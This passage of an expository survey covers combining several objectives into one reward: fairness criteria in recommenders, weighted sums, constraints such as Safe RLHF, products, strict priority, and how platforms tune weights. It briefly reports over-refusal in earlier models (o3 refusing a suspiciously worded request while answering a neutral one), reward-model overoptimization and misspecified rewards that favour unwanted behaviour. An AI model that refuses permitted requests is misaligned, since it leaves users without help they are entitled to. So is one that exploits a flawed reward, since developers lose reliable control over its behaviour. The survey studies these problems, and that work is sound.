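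Hsu and colleagues score equality as well as average utility to choose better global weights. Their equality measure for two groups is D = 1 − 4(s − ½)², where s is one group's share of the combined average utility. D is 1 when the groups are equal and 0 when one group gets everything. In the example, D is almost 1 for job Q and 0.94 for job P, even though job P gives the majority 67% more utility than the minority. The measure would therefore need a large weight in a weighted sum to have much effect. It also assumes that the groups' utilities are on a common scale. Doubling both of the minority's weights would double its measured utility without changing which job it prefers.

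Hsu and colleagues tested the approach on three public datasets (films, clothing and electronics) and one synthetic dataset. They began with models that performed similarly for both groups, split the users 80 to 20, and simulated different preferences. A program then tried different global weights over 20 rounds, recommended the top-ranked of 20 items to each simulated user, and recorded utility and equality. It chose the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. They repeated the 20-round process 20 times.

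Optimising for both utility and equality gave significantly better equality on all four datasets than random search or optimising utility alone. On the electronics data, its average utility was slightly lower than that of random search. On the clothing data, the best weights for utility and for equality lay at opposite ends of the range, so no tuning could achieve both. These results show that the search method works when groups differ as the simulation assumes, but not how large such differences are on a real platform. The study also leaves out creators and repeat visits.

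### Fairness criteria that exclude one another

Even perfect control over the weights would not settle which kind of fairness to pursue. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, examine three reasonable demands on a system that estimates probabilities for members of two groups:

- Calibration: among people in either group who get a score of 0.3, about 30% turn out to be positive cases, for instance people who want to see an advert.
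- Balance for positive cases: people who do want the advert get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for negative cases: people who don't want it also get the same average score in both groups.

Calibration and the two balance conditions can all hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the two groups contain the same share of positive cases. Let p be the share of a group that wants the advert, y the average score of those who do, and x the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so p = (1 − p)x + py. The balance conditions make x and y the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

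Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women want an advert for football, and in both groups the average score is 0.8 for those who want it and 0.2 for those who don't. The men's average score is then 0.56, when it should be 0.6, and the women's is 0.32, when it should be 0.2. Correcting either average breaks the balance between the groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if all three conditions hold approximately, the data must be close to one of the two special cases.

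They connect this to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Critics showed that its errors put Black defendants at a disadvantage, while defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants. Both findings can be true because the two sides used different criteria for fairness.

The theorem concerns predicted probabilities, so it does not by itself rule out any combination of exposure standards. But those standards can also conflict, because equal exposure and exposure in proportion to merit agree only when the groups have the same average merit. In the four-post example, equal exposure gives each group 0.640, while exposure in proportion to merit gives them 0.657 and 0.624. The two standards differ widely for the job applicants with scores near zero.

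A designer who adds one fairness term to a score chooses one criterion of fairness, and giving that term more weight may make the system less fair by other criteria. Using several fairness terms with separate weights at least makes the compromise visible. A single combined fairness number can rise because small creators gain exposure, even while the system serves a minority of users worse than before.

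## What can a weighted sum not express, and what can replace it?

If the designer adds a term for each fairness criterion, or for any other goal, the reward is still a weighted sum. Some reasonable preferences cannot be expressed as one, whatever the weights.

### A balanced option that no weights select

Suppose a system must choose among three options that score between 0 and 1 on each of two goals. Option A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.45, 0.45). None of them dominates another. If the first goal has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, A's total is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is always 0.45. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. If a designer looks for a compromise by raising w from 0 to 1, the choice stays at B until w reaches 0.5, then switches to A.

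On a graph with one goal on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards, without tilting it, to the last option it touches. C lies below the line that joins A and B, so whatever the weights, the sliding line passes C before it reaches the last option. If C scored (0.55, 0.55), it would lie above the line between A and B, and any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

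Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the same is true wherever the Pareto front (the set of all Pareto-optimal options) curves inwards. Pinterest's middle setting lies inside the line that joins the other two, so no weight could put it first.

### When an average is good enough

A defender of weighted sums can reply that losing C does not matter, because a system that alternates between A and B scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than C on both goals.

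Alternating between two options works if the same person receives both and a good result on one occasion makes up for a poor one on another. A music service that wants to offer both familiar songs and discoveries can play familiar songs on Monday and new artists on Tuesday, and the listener still gets a balance of the two over the week.

Meeting two goals, A and B, only on average does not work if half the users always get A and the other half always get B, because every user then goes without one of them. It also does not work when each occasion has to meet both goals. A medical chatbot that alternates between accurate but unreadable answers and readable but wrong ones is worse than one whose answers are all moderately accurate and readable, because the next answer does not undo the harm from a wrong one.

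The order of calculation reflects this difference. Suppose the value of a result is the lower of its two scores. Averaging the scores across occasions first gives alternation a value of 0.5, against 0.45 for C. Taking the lower score on each occasion and then averaging gives alternation a value of 0 and leaves C at 0.45.

### A fixed rate of exchange

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. If helpfulness has weight 1 and safety has weight 10, ten more points of helpfulness offset one lost point of safety, whether the answer was perfectly safe before or already dangerous. Reward models can output any real number, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can always outweigh a given loss of safety. Raising the safety weight to 100 only increases the gain required. It also makes the system give up as many as 100 points of helpfulness for one point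 of safety when the answer is already harmless.

Vamplew and colleagues observe that animals do not trade off their needs at a fixed rate, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. They also suggest that for a self-driving car that has to limit travel time, energy use and expected harm, a reasonable trade-off may well be non-linear. With fixed weights, the car would accept any increase in expected harm that saved enough time, however high the expected harm already was.

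### Goals with different time horizons

A system that plans over many steps may have goals with different time horizons. Reinforcement learning usually handles time with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what can go wrong when two goals have different discount factors. In its example, an agent chooses each day between play, which has a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.5, and work, which has a reward of 0.3 and γ = 0.9. The agent scores each plan by adding the discounted values of the two goals.

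| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the agent faces the same table tomorrow, so it plays again and puts work off another day. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. No combined preference can meet all of these conditions when the goals may have different discount factors:

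- The individual goals and the combination all rank gambles consistently, according to the standard axioms of expected utility.
- The combination ranks tomorrow's actions today in the same way as it will rank them tomorrow.
- If every goal is indifferent between two plans, so is the combination.
- The method works for any set of goals, and every goal counts.

The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that the first and third conditions force the combination to be a weighted sum with the same weights in every situation. Today, the value of the rest of a plan under goal i has weight wᵢγᵢ. Tomorrow its weight will be wᵢ, which the combination's own discount factor γ reduces to wᵢγ in today's terms. Today's and tomorrow's rankings agree for all plans only if wᵢγᵢ = wᵢγ for every goal, so every goal must have the same discount factor.

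An ordinary reward depends only on the current situation and action, so it cannot reflect how often the agent has already played. To fix this, Pitis multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. The agent has to store only one extra number per goal.

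This remedy always applies the first day's priorities, which is a drawback if people's preferences change. Pitis therefore also proposes letting old weights fade gradually. In one example, the preference shifts from constant play to occasional play. With a slow fade, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays every tenth step. This schedule is worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200 by the first day's standards.

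If all goals share a discount factor, a weighted sum of their values meets every condition. The theorem also matters little for a ranker that scores each request separately and does not plan ahead.

### Rules that can select the balanced option

Several other aggregation rules can choose C.

| Rule | A (1, 0) | B (0, 1) | C (0.45, 0.45) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A or B |
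| Highest on goal 1, with at least 0.4 on goal 2 | Excluded | 0 | 0.45 | C |
| Strict priority for goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | A |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.2025 | C |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | C |

### Constraints with a self-adjusting penalty

A constraint replaces the question "How much helpfulness is one unit of harm worth?" with "How much harm is acceptable?" Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to language models. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained one model to predict each. The second, the cost model, gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Training then solves this problem:

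maximise J_R(θ), subject to J_C(θ) ≤ 0

Here θ stands for the language model's parameters, J_R is the average helpfulness reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a margin d that the designers choose. Training maximises J_R − λ·J_C. This is still a weighted sum, but its weight λ (the Lagrange multiplier) changes after each step k:

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α · λₖ · J_C(θₖ)

The constant α sets how fast λ adjusts. In the later rounds, Dai and colleagues used α = 0.04 and d = 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, J_C is 2 and λ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, J_C is −2 and λ falls to about 0.92. The penalty therefore grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below.

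Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model, through three rounds of this training. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model much more helpful. The penalty was not the only cause, because the later rounds also added new adversarial prompts and human labels. A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the self-adjusting penalty. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and the team tried no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

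The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every answer, but switched to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every answer meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires not only the final model but every version that runs during training to meet the limits, including versions that developers alter temporarily to collect feedback.

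The self-adjusting penalty also fails to find option C. Suppose goal 2 must reach at least 0.4. Below λ = 1, the best option is A, which violates this requirement, so λ rises. Above λ = 1, the best option is B, which exceeds the requirement, so λ falls. The system therefore switches between A and B and meets the requirement only on average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) similarly argues that this kind of method guarantees only that requirements are met on average, and that developers cannot average the parameters of a large model.

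*Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead uses a fixed penalty, λ · max(J_C, 0), which is zero whenever the model meets the limit. In the example, exceeding 0.4 then adds nothing to B's score, and C scores highest for any λ above 1.375. The designer has to set λ high enough in advance, and the limit still applies to an average cost.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to deal with imperfect proxies. When training combines several reward models, each is a useful guide only up to some level, which depends on how the models correlate with one another. The constraints stop each reward from passing its useful level, and their Lagrange multipliers serve as weights that change during training. The method depends on locating those levels, and the paper proposes a way to search for them within a single training run.

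Constraints also make training harder. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than standard training because it needs two scoring models and adjusts λ while the language model is changing.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, the system compares options on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. If safety ranks above helpfulness, no gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety.

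Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single number cannot represent such an ordering. Suppose safety can take any real value from 0 to 1. At each safety level, the least and most helpful answers need different scores, and the gaps between those scores must not overlap from one level to another. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there cannot be a separate gap for every safety level.

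If safety has only a few levels, a bounded bonus for other objectives can keep safety first. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of AI search agents, adds at most 0.25 for progress in finding relevant documents to an answer score between 0 and 1. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks one that scores zero. But the bonus can reverse differences smaller than 0.25. An answer that scores 0.6 with no search progress gets 0.60, while one that scores 0.4 with full progress gets 0.65. Gating puts correctness first more strictly by giving the bonus only to answers that have earned the primary reward.

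Strict priority fails when the first goal has a finely graded, noisy score. Two answers almost never tie exactly, so a meaningless difference between 0.9000 and 0.9001 decides the choice, and helpfulness almost never counts. Treating all scores above 0.95 as equal lets helpfulness decide between answers in that range, but then the choice can depend on whether an answer scores 0.949 or 0.951.

### Products and worst-objective rules

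A product, S = x₁ᵃ · x₂ᵇ, rewards balance because a low score on either goal shrinks the whole product. The exponents a and b act as weights. With equal exponents, halving one score cancels doubling the other, so an extra point raises S more on the goal where the option is weaker. The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of logarithms, and *DCEO* starts from that sum in e-commerce search.

When scores are multiplied, a high score on one goal can still make up for a low score on another, unless the low score is zero. For example, an answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.54, more than the 0.50 for an answer with helpfulness 0.5 and perfect safety. If a grader wrongly gives one goal a zero, the whole answer scores zero. A model whose attempts all score zero also cannot learn which was the least bad. Negative scores make the rule meaningless, because two negative scores multiply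 to a positive number.

A worst-objective rule, S = min(x₁, x₂), uses only the lowest objective score. It suits cases where one serious failure spoils the result, but (0.45, 0.99) scores no higher than (0.45, 0.45), and (0.46, 0.46) beats both. If one objective is stuck at a low score, improving the other doesn't raise S. The rule also needs comparable scales, since measuring safety out of 10 instead of out of 1 could change which objective scores lowest.

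### How OpenAI combined helpfulness and safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies scores instead of adding them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on the user's apparent intent. The researchers asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the details of a firing circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a more suspiciously worded one for the same information.

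The new training judges the answer instead. For each answer to a safety-related prompt, the reward is

r = h · s

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's policy gets s = 0, a borderline one something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, meaning that the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Before this stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with alternatives.

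Some invented scores show the effect of multiplying:

| Response to a risky request | h | s | h · s | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 1.5 |

With the sum, a flat refusal gets most of the reward that a useful refusal gets, but with the product it gets a fifth as much. However, the answer with the minor violation gets the highest product, so the rule does not strictly maximise helpfulness "within the safety policy's constraints", as Yuan and colleagues describe the aim. Squaring s would lower that answer's score to 0.39 and put the useful refusal first, but it would add another exponent to choose.

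Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, using an AI model to grade the answers. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, except that answers to malicious prompts about illicit activity were slightly less safe. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and an answer with useful alternatives scores 3.

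Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. These models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method. Even that experiment tested a new policy, new examples and a new reward together. Yuan and colleagues did not compare the product with a weighted sum of the same two scores, so the results don't show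 how much the multiplication contributed.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses an approach closer to strict priority. It keeps the model's decision to refuse and changes only how the refusal reads, making it more explanatory and constructive.

### Keeping several policies

A designer can also postpone choosing a trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues recommend training a set of policies (trained models or ways of behaving) that covers the possible trade-offs, and letting an overseer select one. If priorities change or something goes wrong, the overseer can examine the trade-off and switch to another policy without retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gets some of this flexibility from a single language model by applying the trade-off between helpfulness and harm as the model generates text, without changing its parameters.

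Covering the trade-offs takes more work as the number of goals grows. With ten levels per goal, two goals give 100 combinations and five give 100,000, although many of them will be impossible or not worth keeping. The way the designer builds the set also matters, because training one policy for each of many weight settings would produce A and B repeatedly and never C.

Someone also has to choose among the Pareto-optimal options. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, a commentary on large recommenders, argues that users should be able to state their goals and have the algorithm adjust, instead of companies choosing for them. That would give users control over their own feeds but would not settle conflicts between users and creators.

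### Is one number enough in principle?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that maximising reward, expressed as a single number, is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. According to course slides from McGill University, the motivation is that separate formulations for perception, language and other abilities have brought progress in each area, but researchers have struggled to combine them. Silver and colleagues argue that one reward in a rich environment could require all of these abilities at once. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They also hold that one reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

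Harsanyi's theorem gives this side an even stronger argument. If gambles are ranked consistently on each goal and overall, and gambles that tie on every goal also tie overall, then the overall ranking must come from a weighted sum. On this view, anyone who prefers C to a coin toss between A and B cares about something the two scores leave out, such as balance on each occasion, and should score that too. However, the theorem assumes that each score measures how good a gamble is for its goal, and click probabilities and reward-model outputs don't measure that.

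Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case of several rewards, so methods that handle several are more general. A system that learns about each goal separately can adapt when priorities change, while one that has seen only the total has no basis for doing so. They also consider a single reward dangerous, and compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips.

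Their mathematical objections are narrower than their paper's title suggests. A weighted sum cannot select options where the Pareto front curves inward, but a product or a minimum is also a single number and can select C. A single number can express strict priority unless the first goal varies continuously, and scores stored on a computer do not, because they have a limited number of digits. Pitis's theorem rules out an ordinary step-by-step reward for goals with different time horizons, but not a reward that depends on the past.

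The practical objections are harder to answer. Interconnects accepts that a suitable reward function may exist for any one agent, but doubts that anyone could find it or that it would stay correct for long, especially on a platform that serves many people with conflicting wishes. Using several rewards doesn't remove that difficulty, because the system still has to make some trade-off and may lack a score for the harm that matters. Separate rewards do make mistakes easier to diagnose, though. A safe-completion reward of 0.3 could come from a perfectly safe answer that barely helps or a very helpful answer that breaks the rules, and a developer who keeps only the product of the two scores cannot tell which.

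## How are the weights chosen?

Every aggregation rule has weights, exponents or limits that someone has to set, and at most platforms employees set them. According to Milli and colleagues, product and engineering staff choose weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

An A/B test can show which weights increase a metric, but staff still have to choose the metric. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes how LinkedIn weights and combines several predictions, including whether a member will look at a post for longer than a set time and whether they will like, comment on or share it. LinkedIn's key metrics in live tests are time spent and the number of likes, comments and reshares, which are almost the same behaviours that the feed predicts. These tests can show that new weights increase engagement, but not that members are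 better off.

Surveys provide evidence from outside this circle. YouTube, for example, uses them to estimate how much viewing time people valued. According to a leaked document that Milli and colleagues quote, Facebook instead derived its base weights from experiments measuring what each interaction was worth to the person who made the post, rather than the reader.

### Value, noise and manipulation

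Milli and colleagues propose judging each behaviour by three properties:

- Value-faithfulness: how much more the user tends to do it with an item they value than with one they value less. Likes usually have more of this than clicks.
- Noise: the variance of the model's predictions, which is higher for behaviours with little training data.
- Strategy-robustness: how much it costs producers to provoke the behaviour without making the item any better.

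In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, which ranks items by a weighted sum. The user values one item more than the other, and their utility is the probability that the item they value more comes first.

Suppose for now that producers don't manipulate anything. With two behaviours, the better item leads by w₁VF₁ + w₂VF₂ on average, where VF is value-faithfulness. Prediction errors, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², can reverse this lead. The probability that the better item comes first is

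P = Φ( (w₁VF₁ + w₂VF₂) / √(2(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 2 is there because each item has its own errors. The best weights make the average lead as large as possible relative to the noise. Raising a weight adds to the lead in proportion to VF, but adds to the variance in proportion to wσ². The two effects balance across behaviours when each weight is proportional to VF/σ². For any number of behaviours, the rule is

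w\* ∝ Σ⁻¹VF

where Σ is a table (a diagonal matrix) of the variances.

For example, suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, while recommendations to a friend have a value-faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4. The ratios of value-faithfulness to variance are 0.4 / 0.04 = 10 and 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so clicks should get five times the weight of recommendations, although they are only half as faithful.

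| Weights on clicks and recommendations | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 81.4% |
| 1 to 2, in proportion to faithfulness | 86.5% |
| Equal | 90.0% |
| Clicks only | 92.1% |
| 5 to 1, the optimal rule | 95.3% |

Relying only on the more faithful behaviour gives the worst result in the table. This helps explain why Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, which were much scarcer. The best weights also depend on the prediction model. If more data reduced the variance for recommendations to 0.08, both ratios would be 10 and the two behaviours should have equal weights, even though users had not changed.

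The rule is exact only for the simple model. Milli and colleagues also simulated feeds with more than two items. The rule's weights were close to the best weights when all the valued items had the same average predictions, but clearly different when those averages varied.

### What users and producers want from the weights

Now suppose producers can put effort into provoking each behaviour. Effort e costs a producer ½Ae², where a higher A means the behaviour is harder to manipulate. Both producers have the same costs, so in equilibrium they put in the same effort and neither gains a lead. The better item comes first as often as before, and the best weights for the user don't change.

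The producers are worse off, however, because each has to spend effort just to keep up with the other, and no set of weights is best for both the user and the producers. Suppose in the example that first place is worth 1, the weights add up to 1, and A is 1 for clicks and 10 for recommendations. Under the weights that are best for the user, each producer spends 0.043 on manipulation. Ranking only by recommendations would reduce this to 0.0045, but it would also lower the user's chance of seeing the better item first from 95.3% to 81.4%.

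The finding that manipulation leaves users unharmed depends on the assumptions that both producers have the same costs and that an item's value is fixed. If the producer of the worse item were better at writing misleading headlines, the producers' efforts would not cancel out, and users would also gain from a lower weight on clicks. Milli and colleagues point out that the finding would also not hold if effort made items better.

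Their measure of producer welfare is also narrow. One producer's gain in rank is the other's loss, so average welfare depends only on the effort they spend. It is highest when predictions are so noisy that the ranking is random, because nobody has a reason to manipulate a random ranking. A platform that wanted to reward good work would need a different measure.

### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested the user's rule on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses that people shared on Facebook between 2017 and 2022. For each address, the dataset includes total views and reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger), broken down by age, gender and political leaning.

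The dataset doesn't record what users valued, so the team treated a "love" as one unit of value and counted every other reaction according to its correlation with loves. To estimate the noise, they recalculated the predicted reaction rates on 100 random resamples of 1,000 addresses. They then compared three sets of weights:

- the user-optimal rule, which put the most weight on loves and wows
- value-faithfulness alone, which put the most weight on loves and likes
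- Facebook's own weights at the time, which were 1 for a like and 5 for each of the other five reactions

They estimated the first two sets from one month of 2017 data and used them to rank the next month's links, counting only links with at least 100,000 views. The user-optimal weights produced the highest total value. Their top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality websites than those of either alternative, although the formula accounted for neither. Milli and colleagues show these gains in a chart but don't give their size in the text.

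The results for misinformation and website quality are more persuasive, because they come from fact-checkers and expert ratings. The gain in user value assumes that a love reaction shows value. The test also made prediction easier than it would be in a real feed, because it used reactions from the same month as the links it ranked. Some of the noise may have come from the random errors that Facebook added to protect privacy, which were larger for likes (a standard deviation of 22) than for the other reactions (10). Facebook's engineers would not have had that problem, and their best weight for likes might have been higher. The rankings were not personalised and nobody used them, so the study could not measure how readers or publishers would have responded.

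The theory is most useful to a platform for narrowing the search for weights. If one behaviour is both less faithful and noisier than another, it should have a lower weight, and staff need not run an A/B test of the opposite arrangement. Platforms can measure faithfulness with surveys, and noise by retraining the model on resampled data. Strategy-robustness is the hardest property to measure, because producers take time to adapt and learn tricks from one another. Milli and colleagues suggest interviewing producers.

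### Letting software search for the weights

Testing every combination of weights is impractical. A feed with nine predictions has eight weights to choose, since only the ratios between weights matter. Trying five values for each would give 390,625 combinations, far too many for A/B tests that last two weeks. *piRank* (2022), a description of Facebook's search engine, reports that tuning by hand stopped being practical at around 20 ranking components. An automatic search on recorded data then improved the metric it targeted by 1.23%.

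Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer tests. It starts by testing a few weight settings live. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, then estimates the result of every untested setting and how uncertain that estimate is. The next test uses a setting whose estimate is either good enough or uncertain enough to be worth trying, and the result updates the model.

Meta and LinkedIn both use this method, according to Hsu and colleagues. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) describes a live experiment at Facebook on a system that gathers content from several sources and passes it to a ranking model. The team tuned many settings at once to improve some metrics while keeping others within set limits, and the method allowed for random error in all the measurements. But staff still had to choose which metric to improve and which to protect. If they choose average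 utility, the search will tend to find weights that suit the majority, as in the job-site example.

### Weights that serve a "North Star"

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav et al., 2024) describes a system at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, that treats each choice of weights as an action and learns from the results. The system looks for the weights that most improve a "North Star", the company's name for an overall goal such as long-term growth or keeping users.

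ShareChat's ranking model predicts nine behaviours, including likes, shares and views. The company randomly varied the weights for 4.5 million users and recorded what they did over three weeks. It then used these records to estimate how other weights would have performed, a counterfactual approach like Spotify's.

Almost no user had exactly the weights that the team wanted to evaluate, so the method uses data from users with similar weights and gives more influence to those whose weights are closer. The estimate relies on too few people if the method includes only very close matches, and all weights appear to perform equally well if it includes everyone. The method then picks the weights whose confidence interval has the highest lower end, which prevents a lucky result among a few users from deciding the choice. Standard intervals were too narrow in small samples, but in simulations a correction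 reduced the data needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60.

The North Star, the number of retained users, was too noisy to learn from. When Jeunen and colleagues used it as the goal, the intervals were so wide that they included implausible improvements of up to 300%. The team therefore used a substitute metric, which they had trained on past A/B tests to detect changes in the North Star and identify their direction correctly.

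They tested the learned weights against the existing ones on two short-video platforms for 14 days. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the changes.

| Metric | Platform A: one set of weights, 6.4 million users | Platform B: separate weights for each feed, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
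| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned substitute metric | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The substitute metric improved on both platforms. This is good evidence for the search method, because staff had already tuned the existing weights through several rounds of live experiments. The evidence of a long-term benefit is weaker, because Platform A had no clear change in retention, defined as opening the app the next day. Short-term substitutes have other problems, which matter most for side effects that appear late.

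The method also leaves the choice of goal with the company. Jeunen and colleagues say that it can help a platform decide which Pareto-optimal trade-off to adopt, but it assumes that the platform has already defined success. ShareChat's staff don't have to decide how many likes a share is worth, but they still have to decide whether growth is the right thing to maximise. Two companies with the same users and data but different North Stars would end up with different weights. A post's accuracy, or a small creator's share of exposure, affects the weights only as far as it affects the North Star.

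### Trial and error in reinforcement learning

Designers of reinforcement learning rewards also tune numbers by hand, but they must train a model to see what each change does. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. To test how well this works, the researchers asked 30 experts to design a reward for a very simple task.

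The task takes place on a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The expert chooses a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

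Even here, 53% of the experts wrote rewards that would have led a perfect learner to behave differently from what they wanted. Experts tended to rate how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, rewards of 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being hungry and thirsty seem sensible as ratings, but they can favor an agent that never eats. Over 200 steps, a good agent that is fed for 50, hungry but not thirsty for 70, and hungry and thirsty for 80 earns 50 + 35 = 85. An agent that stays at the water and never eats earns nearly 100.

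The study also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward, which means it worked well with the algorithm or settings they had used for tuning but worse than some other reward when these changed. Booth and colleagues checked this by computer with 5,196 rewards for a similar task. When they changed the algorithm, its learning rate or its discount factor, the new ranking of the rewards correlated little with the old one. These results come from a small grid, so they don't show how common overfitting is in large systems, but they give developers a reason to retest their weights whenever they change the training method, even if the goals stay the same.

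*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as a complete statement of it. A designer chooses a reward with certain situations in mind, so the system should rely on it in those situations and act cautiously in new ones. Booth and colleagues say their findings support this approach, since experts used rewards as rough hints.

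### The crash rates that rewards accept

A designer can also check a reward before training by calculating which trade-offs it implies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They examined ten papers in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions tested gave the drive that crashed a higher total reward.

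They then calculated how often a car could crash before a reward would favour leaving it parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 100 for a collision, and every trip is 10 km long. A successful trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked earns 0. Let p be the chance of success at which driving and parking are equally good:

10p − 95(1 − p) = 0, so p = 95/105 ≈ 0.905

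At that rate the car completes 9.5 trips for every crash and covers 95 + 5 = 100 km per collision. This reward would favour driving over parking for any car that crashes less than once every 100 km. The penalty would have to be a million points to require a million kilometres per collision. With a penalty of 3 points, driving would score higher than parking even if the car were certain to crash halfway, because it would still earn 2 points.

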